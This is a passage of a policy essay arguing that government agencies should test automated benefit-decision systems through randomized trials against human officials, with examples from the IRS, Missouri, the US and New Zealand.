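Parallel running can't show how claimants respond to the system's letters, including whether they appeal or give up. To find out, the agency has to let the system decide some real claims, chosen at random, with a quick appeal to an official. The agency needs about 3,200 valid claims in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in wrongful refusals from 10% to 8%. That is a tiny fraction of SSA's yearly caseload. The trial should stop at parallel running where a mistake could be fatal,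 as with asylum.

If the system only assists staff, the trial must also record whether and how they use it. In 1989 the IRS tested software that guided its telephone staff through the questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. But auditors found that the IRS hadn't considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the budget office withheld further money until the IRS did more testing.

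The agency should publish the error rates of the officials and the system. Its permission to use the system should lapse after, say, two years unless the results meet targets it published before the trial. Coglianese also recommends evaluating a new system early, before the loss of staff expertise becomes irreversible.

All this testing could protect bad human offices by making them hard to replace. Missouri's food-assistance office kept its old process and had too few staff to give applicants the interviews they needed to qualify, until a federal court ordered monitoring of its performance. Ho and colleagues accept the objection and suggest lighter rules for small pilots, more checking after launch, and letting agencies measure staff and software at the same time if no earlier figures exist. An agency that doesn't know how often its officials are wrong shouldn't be able to cite the missing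 data as a reason to keep them.

Two governments required part of such a comparison in 2026. US federal agencies must test a high-impact AI system before using it and assess its expected benefits against their existing processes. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development may automate a decision only if this improves efficiency and effectiveness, and must review its compliance at least every three years. Neither set of rules requires agencies to assign cases at random or publish their officials' error rates. New Zealand's standard covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, but the American definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A federal program that averaged incomes as Robodebt did would therefore be exempt.
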